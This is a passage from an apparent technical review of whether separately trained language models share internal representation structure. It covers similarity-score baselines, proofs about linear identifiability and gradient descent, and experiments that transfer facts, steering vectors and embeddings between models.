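Width alone can produce a score close to 0.864. Models with around 7 billion parameters typically have about 4,096 dimensions. With 800 inputs, the formula above gives unrelated models of that width a CKA of about 0.84 if their variance is evenly spread. Real activations are rarely that even, and training may make them less even by creating dominant directions, which would change the baseline. The difference between 0.864 and 0.612 could therefore be partly a difference in baselines, and so could the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 at the decision layer. Usama and Chang test their main comparisons for statistical significance but don't calibrate the scores, so we can't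 tell how much of either difference would remain after calibration.

Gröger and colleagues fed the same random numbers into two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with the networks' width while the calibrated score stayed at zero, so width produced the whole increase.

But a faulty score can't fully explain the language model results. Usama and Chang also compared nearest neighbours, and the untrained models were again more alike than the trained ones, at 0.592 against 0.435. With 800 problems and a handful of neighbours, chance would give about 0.01, so untrained models do place many of the same problems close to each other.

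This agreement most likely comes from the problems themselves. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, explain that if two pictures are similar pixel by pixel, almost any network, trained or not, will give them similar activations in its early layers. They scrambled two image networks with random noise, compared their first layers and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on other pictures scored only 0.95. The researchers then measured how similar the pictures themselves were and subtracted the part of each network's similarities that this predicted. After this correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The comparison used only 20 pictures, so width must have inflated the raw scores too. In a larger test, they checked whether CKA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained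 networks from pairs of random ones. Halfway through the networks, ordinary CKA identified at most 28 per cent of the trained pairs, while the corrected version identified all of them. In the deepest layers, neither version identified any.

Something similar probably happens with text. Language models combine information from different tokens through attention, and an untrained model attends to all tokens about equally, so it roughly averages them. Two problems that share many words will therefore have similar representations in any untrained model. Architecture contributes to this, because a network that thoroughly scrambled its inputs would not preserve their similarities, but the similarities themselves come from the test problems. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, a representation depends on the inputs as well as on the model, so the choice of inputs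 can affect how similar two models appear.

We also can't subtract the untrained models' score from the trained models' score and treat the difference as learned structure. Two untrained models might agree because both group problems by wording, then agree after training because both group them by subject. The score after training could be lower even if it came entirely from learned structure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* gives some evidence of learned structure. Three of its four models placed topically related concepts close together, which random word vectors would not do. Only one of the four did so reliably for synonyms in different wording. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models had learned which words occur together in text more than what the words mean.

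Usama and Chang's figures also depend heavily on the choice of layer. Trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained average, but 0.000 in the embedding layer, where a model looks up a vector for each token. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies. It could also arise if every prompt ended with the same token, because the embedding at that position would then be identical for every problem, leaving no variation to compare.

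Their experiment shows that a high raw score is poor evidence of convergence through learning, but it doesn't establish that the similarity between trained models is mostly architectural. To establish that, they would have to calibrate both scores, remove the similarity of the inputs, and find that the remaining similarity was about the same with and without training.

### Interpretable features without training

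Comparisons of individual features have a similar problem. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature a sparse autoencoder finds. If a second language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active, the researchers count the feature as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these metrics on models that had learned nothing. (A transformer is the attention-based design that almost all large language models use.) In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they either replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread or restored the weights from before training. In the largest model, features from the random versions were about as interpretable as features from the trained one. The gap was wider in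 the smallest model. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and interpretability fell to near chance.

The control suggests that a sparse autoencoder finds features in random models because language is sparse, in that any given word is absent from most sentences. Random layers largely preserve this pattern as long as a token always enters the network as the same vector, so the autoencoder can recover it. The features it finds in random models are simple. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to, and in random models most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, this number grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

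If a study finds a feature for the word "hospital" in two models, this may show only that both were given text containing that word. A shared feature that responds to hospitals, ambulances and surgeons, in several different wordings, is harder to explain that way. Studies that match features across models need to run the same matching on untrained copies and report separately on features that respond to more than a few tokens. Results like McCann's, in which a sparse autoencoder from one copy of Pythia worked on another after a rotation, need the same checks. His result is evidence about learning to the extent that untrained copies match less well. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders have found what trained models learn, not that the autoencoders miss it.

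### Baselines for a claim about training data

A claim that training data makes two models alike needs at least three comparisons. The first is with shuffled pairs, which gives the score for models whose representations are unrelated. Shuffling across all inputs may set this baseline too low. If the inputs are 200 mathematics problems and 200 science questions, two models will score above it just by separating the subjects. Shuffling only within each subject, as Gröger and colleagues recommend for grouped data, tests whether the models agree on anything beyond that separation.

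Comparing untrained models with the same two architectures on the same inputs shows how much similarity exists before training. Shuffling can't measure this, because it also destroys the similarity that comes from the inputs.

The third comparison is with a model trained on the same data from a different random seed. Its score is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound, and it is needed because even closely related models score well below 1. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found a nearest-neighbour score of only about 0.5 between a language model that generates text and one that produces embeddings for search.

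Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models trained on entirely different documents have a nearest-neighbour score of 0.50, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairs and 0.20 for untrained models. To tell how much sharing documents matters, we need a third baseline, which is the score between one of the models and a second version trained on the same documents with a new seed. If that pair scores 0.55, sharing every document makes hardly any difference, which is evidence against the claim that models are similar because they trained on the same documents. If it scores 0.90, the documents matter a great deal. This baseline is the hardest of the three to obtain for commercial models, because outsiders have neither the training data nor the means to repeat the run.

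## Mathematical reasons why text statistics could fix the structure

The sceptic's argument assumes that models that learn the same regularities end up with similar representations. Similarity scores can't establish this, because they measure how closely two models match, not why they match. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal behaviours that a theory of deep learning is needed to explain. Researchers have proved versions of the assumption for simplified models, and have also proved that it can fail when two models' predictions are close but not identical.

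### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the representations of the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Historical years form a curve, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its representation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all three patterns to how often words occur near each other.

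Their proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and learn only from counts of word pairs. Let P_ij be how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, as a share of all such pairs, and let P_i be the overall share of word i. The model learns a table whose entries are approximately

**M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))**

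The entry M_ij is zero if words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Training finds a vector w_i for each word so that the dot products w_i · w_j are as close as possible to M_ij across all pairs.

In an invented table of the four seasons, each season has a strength of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season.

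| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, because the strength depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. To find the vectors, we need the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers that the table only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. For example, applying the spring row to the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 2, which is twice the pattern's first number. The other rows also give twice the corresponding numbers in the pattern, so the eigenvalue is 2.

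| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the vectors, with a size proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern gives all seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the last has an eigenvalue of zero, so it contributes nothing. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in calendar order.

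The patterns stay the same if we replace 2, 1 and 0 with any a, b and c. The two patterns that form the square each have an eigenvalue of a − c, and the alternating pattern has a − 2b + c, which is smaller whenever neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. With twelve months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue if co-occurrence falls off steadily with distance, and its sine and cosine place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples, which bend the circle into a saddle when we plot a third dimension. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

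Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. How often two months co-occurred depended mostly on the interval between them. The word vectors had the predicted shapes, and so did the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their overall scale. The proof covers only word vectors, and Gemma was the only full language model in the comparison. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models learn simple statistics such as pair counts before more complex ones, which is one reason the theory might extend to other language models.

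The exceptions also help show where the structure comes from. The passage of time explains the general shape of the curve for years. The kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily, reflect what writers care about. "May" falls out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, though Gemma moves it closer to the circle when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Gemma also gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar representations because it processes numbers digit by digit, so that similarity comes from the model.

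### Removing the months' own statistics

The model could learn the circle from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues summarise their test of this explanation as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, they instead set every month-to-month entry in the table to zero, the value expected if months co-occurred only by chance. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test, because it would also have removed some pairings between months and other words.

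When each vector had 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May"). The vectors' dot products were close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary still reflects the order of the months. To extend the seasons example, suppose we set all sixteen entries in the table to zero and add four helper words, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". Each belongs to one season and co-occurs with the seasons and the other helpers in the original pattern of 2, 1, 0, 1. If the model has only three numbers per word, its best fit to the larger table puts the seasons back at the corners of a square, about two-thirds as large as before. Three dimensions can't capture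 both the seasonal pattern and the missing block, and the pattern accounts for more of the table.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with real text. The seasonal pattern's eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while erasing the month-to-month statistics always changes 144 entries. Karkada and colleagues also built a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month-to-month entries, and recovered the calendar order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost.

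So pair counts are enough to produce the circle in a learner that compresses them into vectors this way, which supports the sceptic's view that text could explain the similarity. But the result also weakens the same-documents claim, because if the seasonal pattern is spread over much of the vocabulary, any large English corpus probably contains it. Two models could then form the same circle even if their training texts had no sentences in common.

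Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, this theory doesn't show whether the structure comes from the world or from the people who wrote the text. Karkada and colleagues derive the symmetry from a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes each word more common around its own season. The derivation doesn't depend on where that variable comes from. "Ski" goes with "December" partly because of snow and partly because of where the writers live. Australians ski in July, so a model trained only on Australian text should form the same circle of months but place "ski" on the opposite side.

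### Identical predictions give matching final layers

A more general result covers any model that turns its final representation into predictions in the standard way, including most language models that predict the next token. Let f(x) be the model's final representation of a text x, and let g(y) be a vector that the model has learned for each possible next token y. The probability of y is

**p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)**

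where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models make identical predictions, a linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. The proof is short.

1. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide their probabilities. Z(x) cancels, so log(p(a | x) / p(b | x)) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).
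2. A second model, with functions f′ and g′, makes the same predictions. Its ratios are therefore the same, and (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
3. If the representations have m dimensions, repeat this for m pairs of tokens. Collect the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences as the columns of L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The same matrix A works for every text x.

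Step 4 requires m pairs of output tokens whose differences point in independent directions, which takes at least m + 1 tokens. Language models easily meet this requirement in practice. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions.

The theorem supports the sceptic's premise because the proof uses nothing about the models except their predictions. The two networks can have different architectures, and the text can be about anything. If two corpora have the same probabilities for what comes next, models that learn those probabilities perfectly will match even if the corpora share no documents.

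However, the theorem allows larger differences than researchers usually find. A linear map can stretch as well as rotate. Suppose one model represents three texts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first text is closer to the second than to the third. If we multiply every text's first coordinate by 3 and divide every token's first coordinate by 3, the predictions don't change, but the first text is now closer to the third. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on CKA or mutual nearest neighbours, since stretching can change both. McCann's copies of Pythia matched after a rotation alone, which is more agreement than identical predictions require.

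The theorem also applies only to the final layer, and only to models with the same vocabulary and number of dimensions. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align the models' representations. The final layers matched more closely than three earlier layers, as they expected. This result is suggestive, but the four models have different numbers of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Researchers who search all layers for the best match may also be reporting similarity in layers that no such theorem covers.

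### Nearly identical predictions are not enough

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between their probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Minimising the standard training loss also minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee similar representations. Such a guarantee would have helped the sceptic.

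The reason is that rare tokens barely affect the divergence. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of about 0.999, but one gives "banana" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This difference adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But the log of the ratio of the "Paris" and "banana" probabilities differs by about 6.9 between the models, and the proof above depends on those log ratios. Language models may be especially prone to this, since usually only a few next tokens are plausible.

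Nielsen and colleagues use this gap to construct pairs of models. In the first model, the representations of texts form clusters, each near the vector of its correct token. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so no linear map can align the two models' representations. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models more confident in the correct token and brings their predictions together. In one test, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

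The effect also appears in trained networks, although the evidence is less clear-cut. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run's representations, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other's they lay between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. But the divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes. This pair shows that training on the same data to nearly equal performance can produce different structures, but it doesn't show that models with near-identical predictions often differ in this way.

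A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows what kind of closeness would be enough. A token's logit is its raw score f(x) · g(y), before the model converts the scores into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their final representations must be nearly related by a linear map. A small KL divergence can guarantee this as well, but only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. In that case,

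**(logit distance)² ≤ (4 × (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence**

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001, which would be very small for two separately trained models, gives no useful guarantee.

The follow-up also tested this in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On artificial data, students trained to minimise the KL divergence were as accurate as their teachers (99.9 per cent), but their mean canonical correlation with the teachers was only 0.58. Students trained to match the logits reached 0.999. On photographs from 100 classes, the correlations were 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the logit-matching students. In a third test, on pictures of birds, a linear probe could identify attributes such as crest colour from the teachers' representations, but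 it did little better than chance with those of the KL students. None of these networks were language models, but the results show that two networks can give nearly the same answers without sharing a linear structure.

This weakens the causal version of the sceptic's argument. Two models can learn the text almost perfectly and still have different structures. If language models develop similar structure anyway, something besides their success at prediction must help explain it. Network size is one candidate. In a small classification task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks made more similar predictions, by a stricter measure than KL divergence, and had more similar representations.

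### What gradient descent adds

Another candidate is the training algorithm, gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When many solutions fit the data equally well, gradient descent tends to reach some rather than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to explain why models often represent a concept as a single direction, so that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

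In their model of language, each token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male. A text determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

Text statistics alone can produce parallel differences. By step 1 of the proof above, the log odds of "king" against "queen" are (g(king) − g(queen)) · f(x). Suppose that, in every text that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts involved. Then the king–queen and man–woman differences have the same dot product with each of those texts' representations, so they must agree in every direction those texts span. Real text rarely meets this condition, since the odds that a monarch is male differ from the odds that a nurse is.

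Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent can produce the same result without this condition. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model represents a text that implies a man as (1, 1) and one that implies a woman as (−1, 1). Let v = (v₁, v₂) be the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". To predict "king" after the first text and "queen" after the second, the model needs v · (1, 1) to be large and positive and v · (−1, 1) to be large and negative. A simplified loss for this is

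**exp(−v₁ − v₂) + exp(−v₁ + v₂)**

A long enough v in any direction within 45 degrees of (1, 0) makes this as small as we like, so the data alone don't determine the direction. Gradient descent keeps increasing v₁ and shrinks v₂ towards zero, which turns v towards (1, 0), the direction that separates the two texts by the widest margin. If the king–queen difference starts at (0, 1) and the man–woman difference at (0, −1), they start out opposite but end up pointing the same way.

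The theorem behind this covers only part of the training problem, with just two texts, fixed text representations and a simplified loss like the one above. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on artificial data that followed their assumptions, linear structure appeared even if they generated the probabilities and the relations between concepts at random. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, including that models tend to represent independent concepts at nearly right angles. This could help explain why distances and angles are meaningful in language models, even though a model could make identical predictions without meaningful distances and angles.

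On a sceptical reading, text can supply a concept without determining how the model represents it. Two models may both represent gender because their training text distinguishes men from women, but gradient descent may be the reason each represents it as a single direction. If linear structure appears even with random statistics, finding it in two models reveals little about their training text. It also doesn't support the universal-structure claim, because the bias toward linear structure comes from the learner. The theory also takes its list of concepts as given and doesn't explain where they come from.

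## Comparisons of released language models

The theorems do not establish how similar real models are. Most of the evidence comes from models that companies and research groups have released for download. Researchers who compare these models do not control how they were trained, but can read their activations. In recent experiments, researchers have also moved representations from one model into another to test whether the representations still work.

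### Moving a fact between models

Two models can get a high similarity score even if neither could use the other's representations. *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's representations. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model outputs "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's activations at the word "France", converted them to the first model's coordinates, and substituted them for the first model's activations at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the first model then output "Paris". This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal state while a model runs to see whether the output changes accordingly.

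The experiment relies on a common account of how language models recall facts, in which early and middle layers build a key at the last token of the subject and later layers use it to look up the answer in the weights. Cheng and colleagues swapped only the key, so "Paris" had to come from the first model's own weights.

They converted a key z from model A to model B with

**z′ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)**

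where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is a Procrustes rotation and s is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two sets of keys. They fitted R and s on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the best layers on a second set of facts, and tested the result on subjects that appeared in neither set.

The test covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters. The median success rate was 41 per cent, and no pair fell below 34 per cent. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 per cent. Swapping in the recipient's own key for "France" worked only 55 per cent of the time, so a transferred key was about three-quarters as effective. Transferring keys through a third model achieved 99 per cent of the success rate of a direct transfer. Transferred keys also recovered 18 per cent of the facts that the recipient had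 stored but failed to recall when prompted.

Maps that can stretch as well as rotate rarely did better than a rotation alone. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such a map, did better than the rotation in 1 pair and worse in 11, partly because it produced keys of the wrong size. After the keys were rescaled, it did better in 4 pairs and worse in 3. A rotation therefore seems sufficient, though stretching isn't harmful in itself.

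Cheng and colleagues tested each pair of models only on facts that both could recall, such as capitals and who wrote particular books. This choice probably made agreement more likely. Text on the web repeats many such facts, so a sceptic would most expect two models to agree on them.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports less success. For three pairs of left-to-right models, a small network learned to translate one model's representation of a question into the other's. The translation was closest to the correct question, out of 20, between 45 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. For the encoder of FLAN-T5, it did no better than chance. The researchers then inserted the translated states into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question. It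 did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none of the 60 trials with Mistral as the recipient. Even in the successful trials, the resemblance was weak. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals. The experiment was small, and two of its models ran in a compressed form, so its failures don't outweigh the 20 successful pairs in "Plato's Key". But they do show that a model may be unable to use a translated representation even when it matches the model's own fairly well.

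### Borrowed steering vectors

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, which makes it more likely to produce a certain word or kind of answer. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) used linear maps to carry such vectors between models, including from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.

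Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied this for whole vocabularies. For each word t, they calculated

**v_t = Jᵀu_t**

Here u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t at its output, and J is a matrix that describes how a small change at an earlier layer alters the final layer, averaged over passages from Wikipedia. The resulting vector, v_t, is the direction in which a small change at the earlier layer raises the word's score the most. If two models arrange these vectors similarly, they respond similarly to such changes, which is a stronger kind of agreement than placing the same inputs close together.

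Murphy and Brostow compared 23 base models (models not yet tuned to act as assistants) from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. Across 207 pairs from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output vectors u_t account for some of this similarity, since they scored 0.64 on their own. When Murphy and Brostow kept the trained output vectors but replaced the inner layers with random ones, the score was 0.57, so the trained inner layers add about 0.21.

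Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to steer one model with another's vectors for 300 new words. Steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" much more than that of "carburetor". They measured these side effects on 2,499 other words and compared them with the side effects of the steered model's own vector. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers, or 92 per cent of what the best linear map achieved.

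A rotation does surprisingly well, given that Roeder and colleagues' theorem also allows models with identical predictions to differ by stretching. Murphy and Brostow explain part of this. Most language models rescale each internal vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. The next step of the computation can compensate for a rotation but not for an uneven stretch, so the angles between a model's vectors are not arbitrary. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. They suggest that both may have learned the same relations among concepts from a shared world, but they haven't tested this.

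### Directions from one concept to another

If two models differ by a rotation, the arrow from "cat" to "dog" in one should point the same way as in the other once the rotation is undone. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured this in 44 models, 19 of them language models. For inputs i and j, with representations a in one model and b in the other, their score is

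**cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)**

which is 1 when the two arrows are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. They first reduced each model to 500 dimensions and gave every dimension the same variance, so that a few dominant directions could not decide the score. They fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 items and tested it on others.

Between language models, the average score was 0.73 for photograph captions and 0.91 for concepts. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement. Usama and Chang found the opposite with raw CKA, so the choice of measure seems to matter a great deal. "Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer" compared Qwen2 with FLAN-T5 and found that training lowered raw CKA from about 0.81 to 0.01 but raised the nearest-neighbour score from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30.

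Two details of Shang and colleagues' method make their results less striking. They split the concepts at random, without keeping related ones together, so a rotation fitted on one breed of dog could be tested on another. They conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the inputs' positions, which scored only 0.36 for both captions and concepts. But before comparing positions, they shifted each model's vectors by that model's own average. The shift lowers the score for positions when the averages differ, but it doesn't affect directions because it cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another. Some of the gap between 0.36 and 0.91 must therefore come from the shift.

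### Matching features and translating embeddings

Earlier, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that the features sparse autoencoders find in one model might relate to each other in a similar way to those found in another, even if the features themselves differ. They ran the same text through both models, paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most with its own, and compared how the paired features were arranged in each model. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more alike than those of features paired at random.

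But their procedure made a match more likely. They discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept a pair of features only if the tokens that most activated each one had a keyword in common. The method also works only for models that divide text into the same tokens, so most of the comparisons were between closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia, or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

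Research in 2025 found that many features are specific to one autoencoder. Even when features match, a tool built for one model may not work on another. In McCann's LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, a common test that compares features' output vectors directly showed that copies of Pythia had learned the same features, but an autoencoder from one copy failed on another without a rotation.

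All of these methods need matched examples, such as "France" in both models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not. It applies to embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. The system, vec2vec, is trained on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, and learns to translate between them. Training rewards translations that a second network cannot distinguish from the target model's real vectors, that return to the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. For this to work, the two sets of vectors must have overall shapes similar enough to reveal which regions correspond.

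The table gives the share of passages for which the correct vector, out of about 8,000 candidates, was the closest to the translated one. GTE, Stella and E5 started from the weights of BERT, an older Google language model, while GTR and Granite started from other networks.

| From → to | Same starting network | No translation | Translated, questions and Wikipedia | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
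| GTE → Stella | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE → E5 | Yes | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| GTR → Granite | No | 0% | 99% | 51% |
| Granite → GTE | No | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR → E5 | No | 0% | 84% | 1% |

Vec2vec translated almost perfectly even between models with different starting networks when the text resembled its training data, but it often failed for these pairs on medical records. The shared shape may depend on the kind of text, or vec2vec may have learned a map that only works for familiar text. Its training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the neural translator with linear transformations.

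### Overlapping training text

The models in all of these comparisons were trained on overlapping text, which weakens the comparisons as evidence about causes. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that completely independent training data is "unattainable" for models of this size. They note that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on many of the same sources, including books, Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They call models independently trained if the developers made separate choices about architecture, training and data selection, even when they used some of the same documents.

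The paper gives three reasons to think that overlap in training data isn't the whole explanation. First, its result for untrained networks rules out architecture as the only cause, but both trained models in a pair may still have been trained on the same pages. Second, models of very different scale, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Bloomz with 560 million, still scored 0.61. This shows that the agreement doesn't require models of equal ability, but it doesn't test models trained on separate documents. Third, language models also agree to some extent with image models, which bears more on whether human prose is responsible than on which documents two language models share.

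The models might agree mainly because they have learned which words occur together. That would fit the weaker clustering of synonyms in "Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer". Murphy and Brostow tested this explanation by subtracting what co-occurrence could predict, using the log ratio from Karkada and colleagues' theory and GloVe, an older set of word vectors learned from co-occurrence counts. The similarity between models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

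The similarity between the models therefore goes beyond which words occur together. But CKA measures how well the remaining structure matches, not how much of it remains, so the result doesn't mean that co-occurrence explains only 0.06 of the similarity. Other patterns in human text could still explain the remaining similarity. A language model predicts each token from a long passage, so the models could share patterns of grammar, argument or storytelling that no table of word pairs contains.

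A rough test of whether shared documents drive the similarity is to compare pairs of models from the same developer with pairs from different developers. Models from the same developer presumably share more of their data, so if the claim is right, facts should transfer more easily between them. In "Plato's Key", the median success rate was 43 per cent for the nine pairs within a family and 40 per cent for the eleven pairs across families. As a share of the success rate with the recipient's own keys, the pairs across families did slightly better, at 75 per cent against 69. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because there are few pairs, and sharing more documents would add little if every large corpus already contains the common facts many times over.

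Models within the same family can be very similar. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) compared Pythia models of different sizes with the largest (12 billion parameters) and found a CKA above 0.90 even for the smallest (14 million). These models share a developer and a design, so their similarity can't be attributed to their training data alone. The usual doubts about uncalibrated CKA also apply.

### Learning from other models

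Language models might also develop similar internal structure because some are trained on the outputs of others. Developers sometimes do this deliberately, through distillation. It can also happen by accident, when text generated by one model ends up in the training data of a later one.

Shang and colleagues show that distillation can make internal structure more alike, though only for image models. They trained one network to reproduce another's similarities between pictures, and the directional agreement in the deep layers rose from 0.48 to 0.74 within ten passes through the data. But this kind of distillation gives the student access to the teacher's representations, whereas a language model trained on another model's text gets only the words. Nielsen and colleagues gave their students more than text, by providing the teacher's full output probabilities, but those trained to minimise the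 KL divergence still often ended up with a different structure.

Released language models write similar text. A team led by Liwei Jiang asked 25 models for 50 responses each to the prompt "write a metaphor about time", according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity as models converge*. Almost all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. On average, answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were 81 per cent similar, and the two models sometimes used identical phrases. The team suggests that shared data pipelines, synthetic text or similar methods of tuning assistants may be the cause, but has not tested these explanations. Similar answers don't show that the models have similar internal structure.

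Neither synthetic text nor assistant tuning seems necessary for the internal similarity. "Plato's Key" and Murphy and Brostow's study both used base models, so shared methods of tuning assistants can't explain their results. Base models may still have been trained on text written by chatbots, but Murphy and Brostow's set includes Pythia. It was trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI assembled in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. Murphy and Brostow single out only Gemma 3, not Pythia, as less aligned with the other families.

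### Copied recipes

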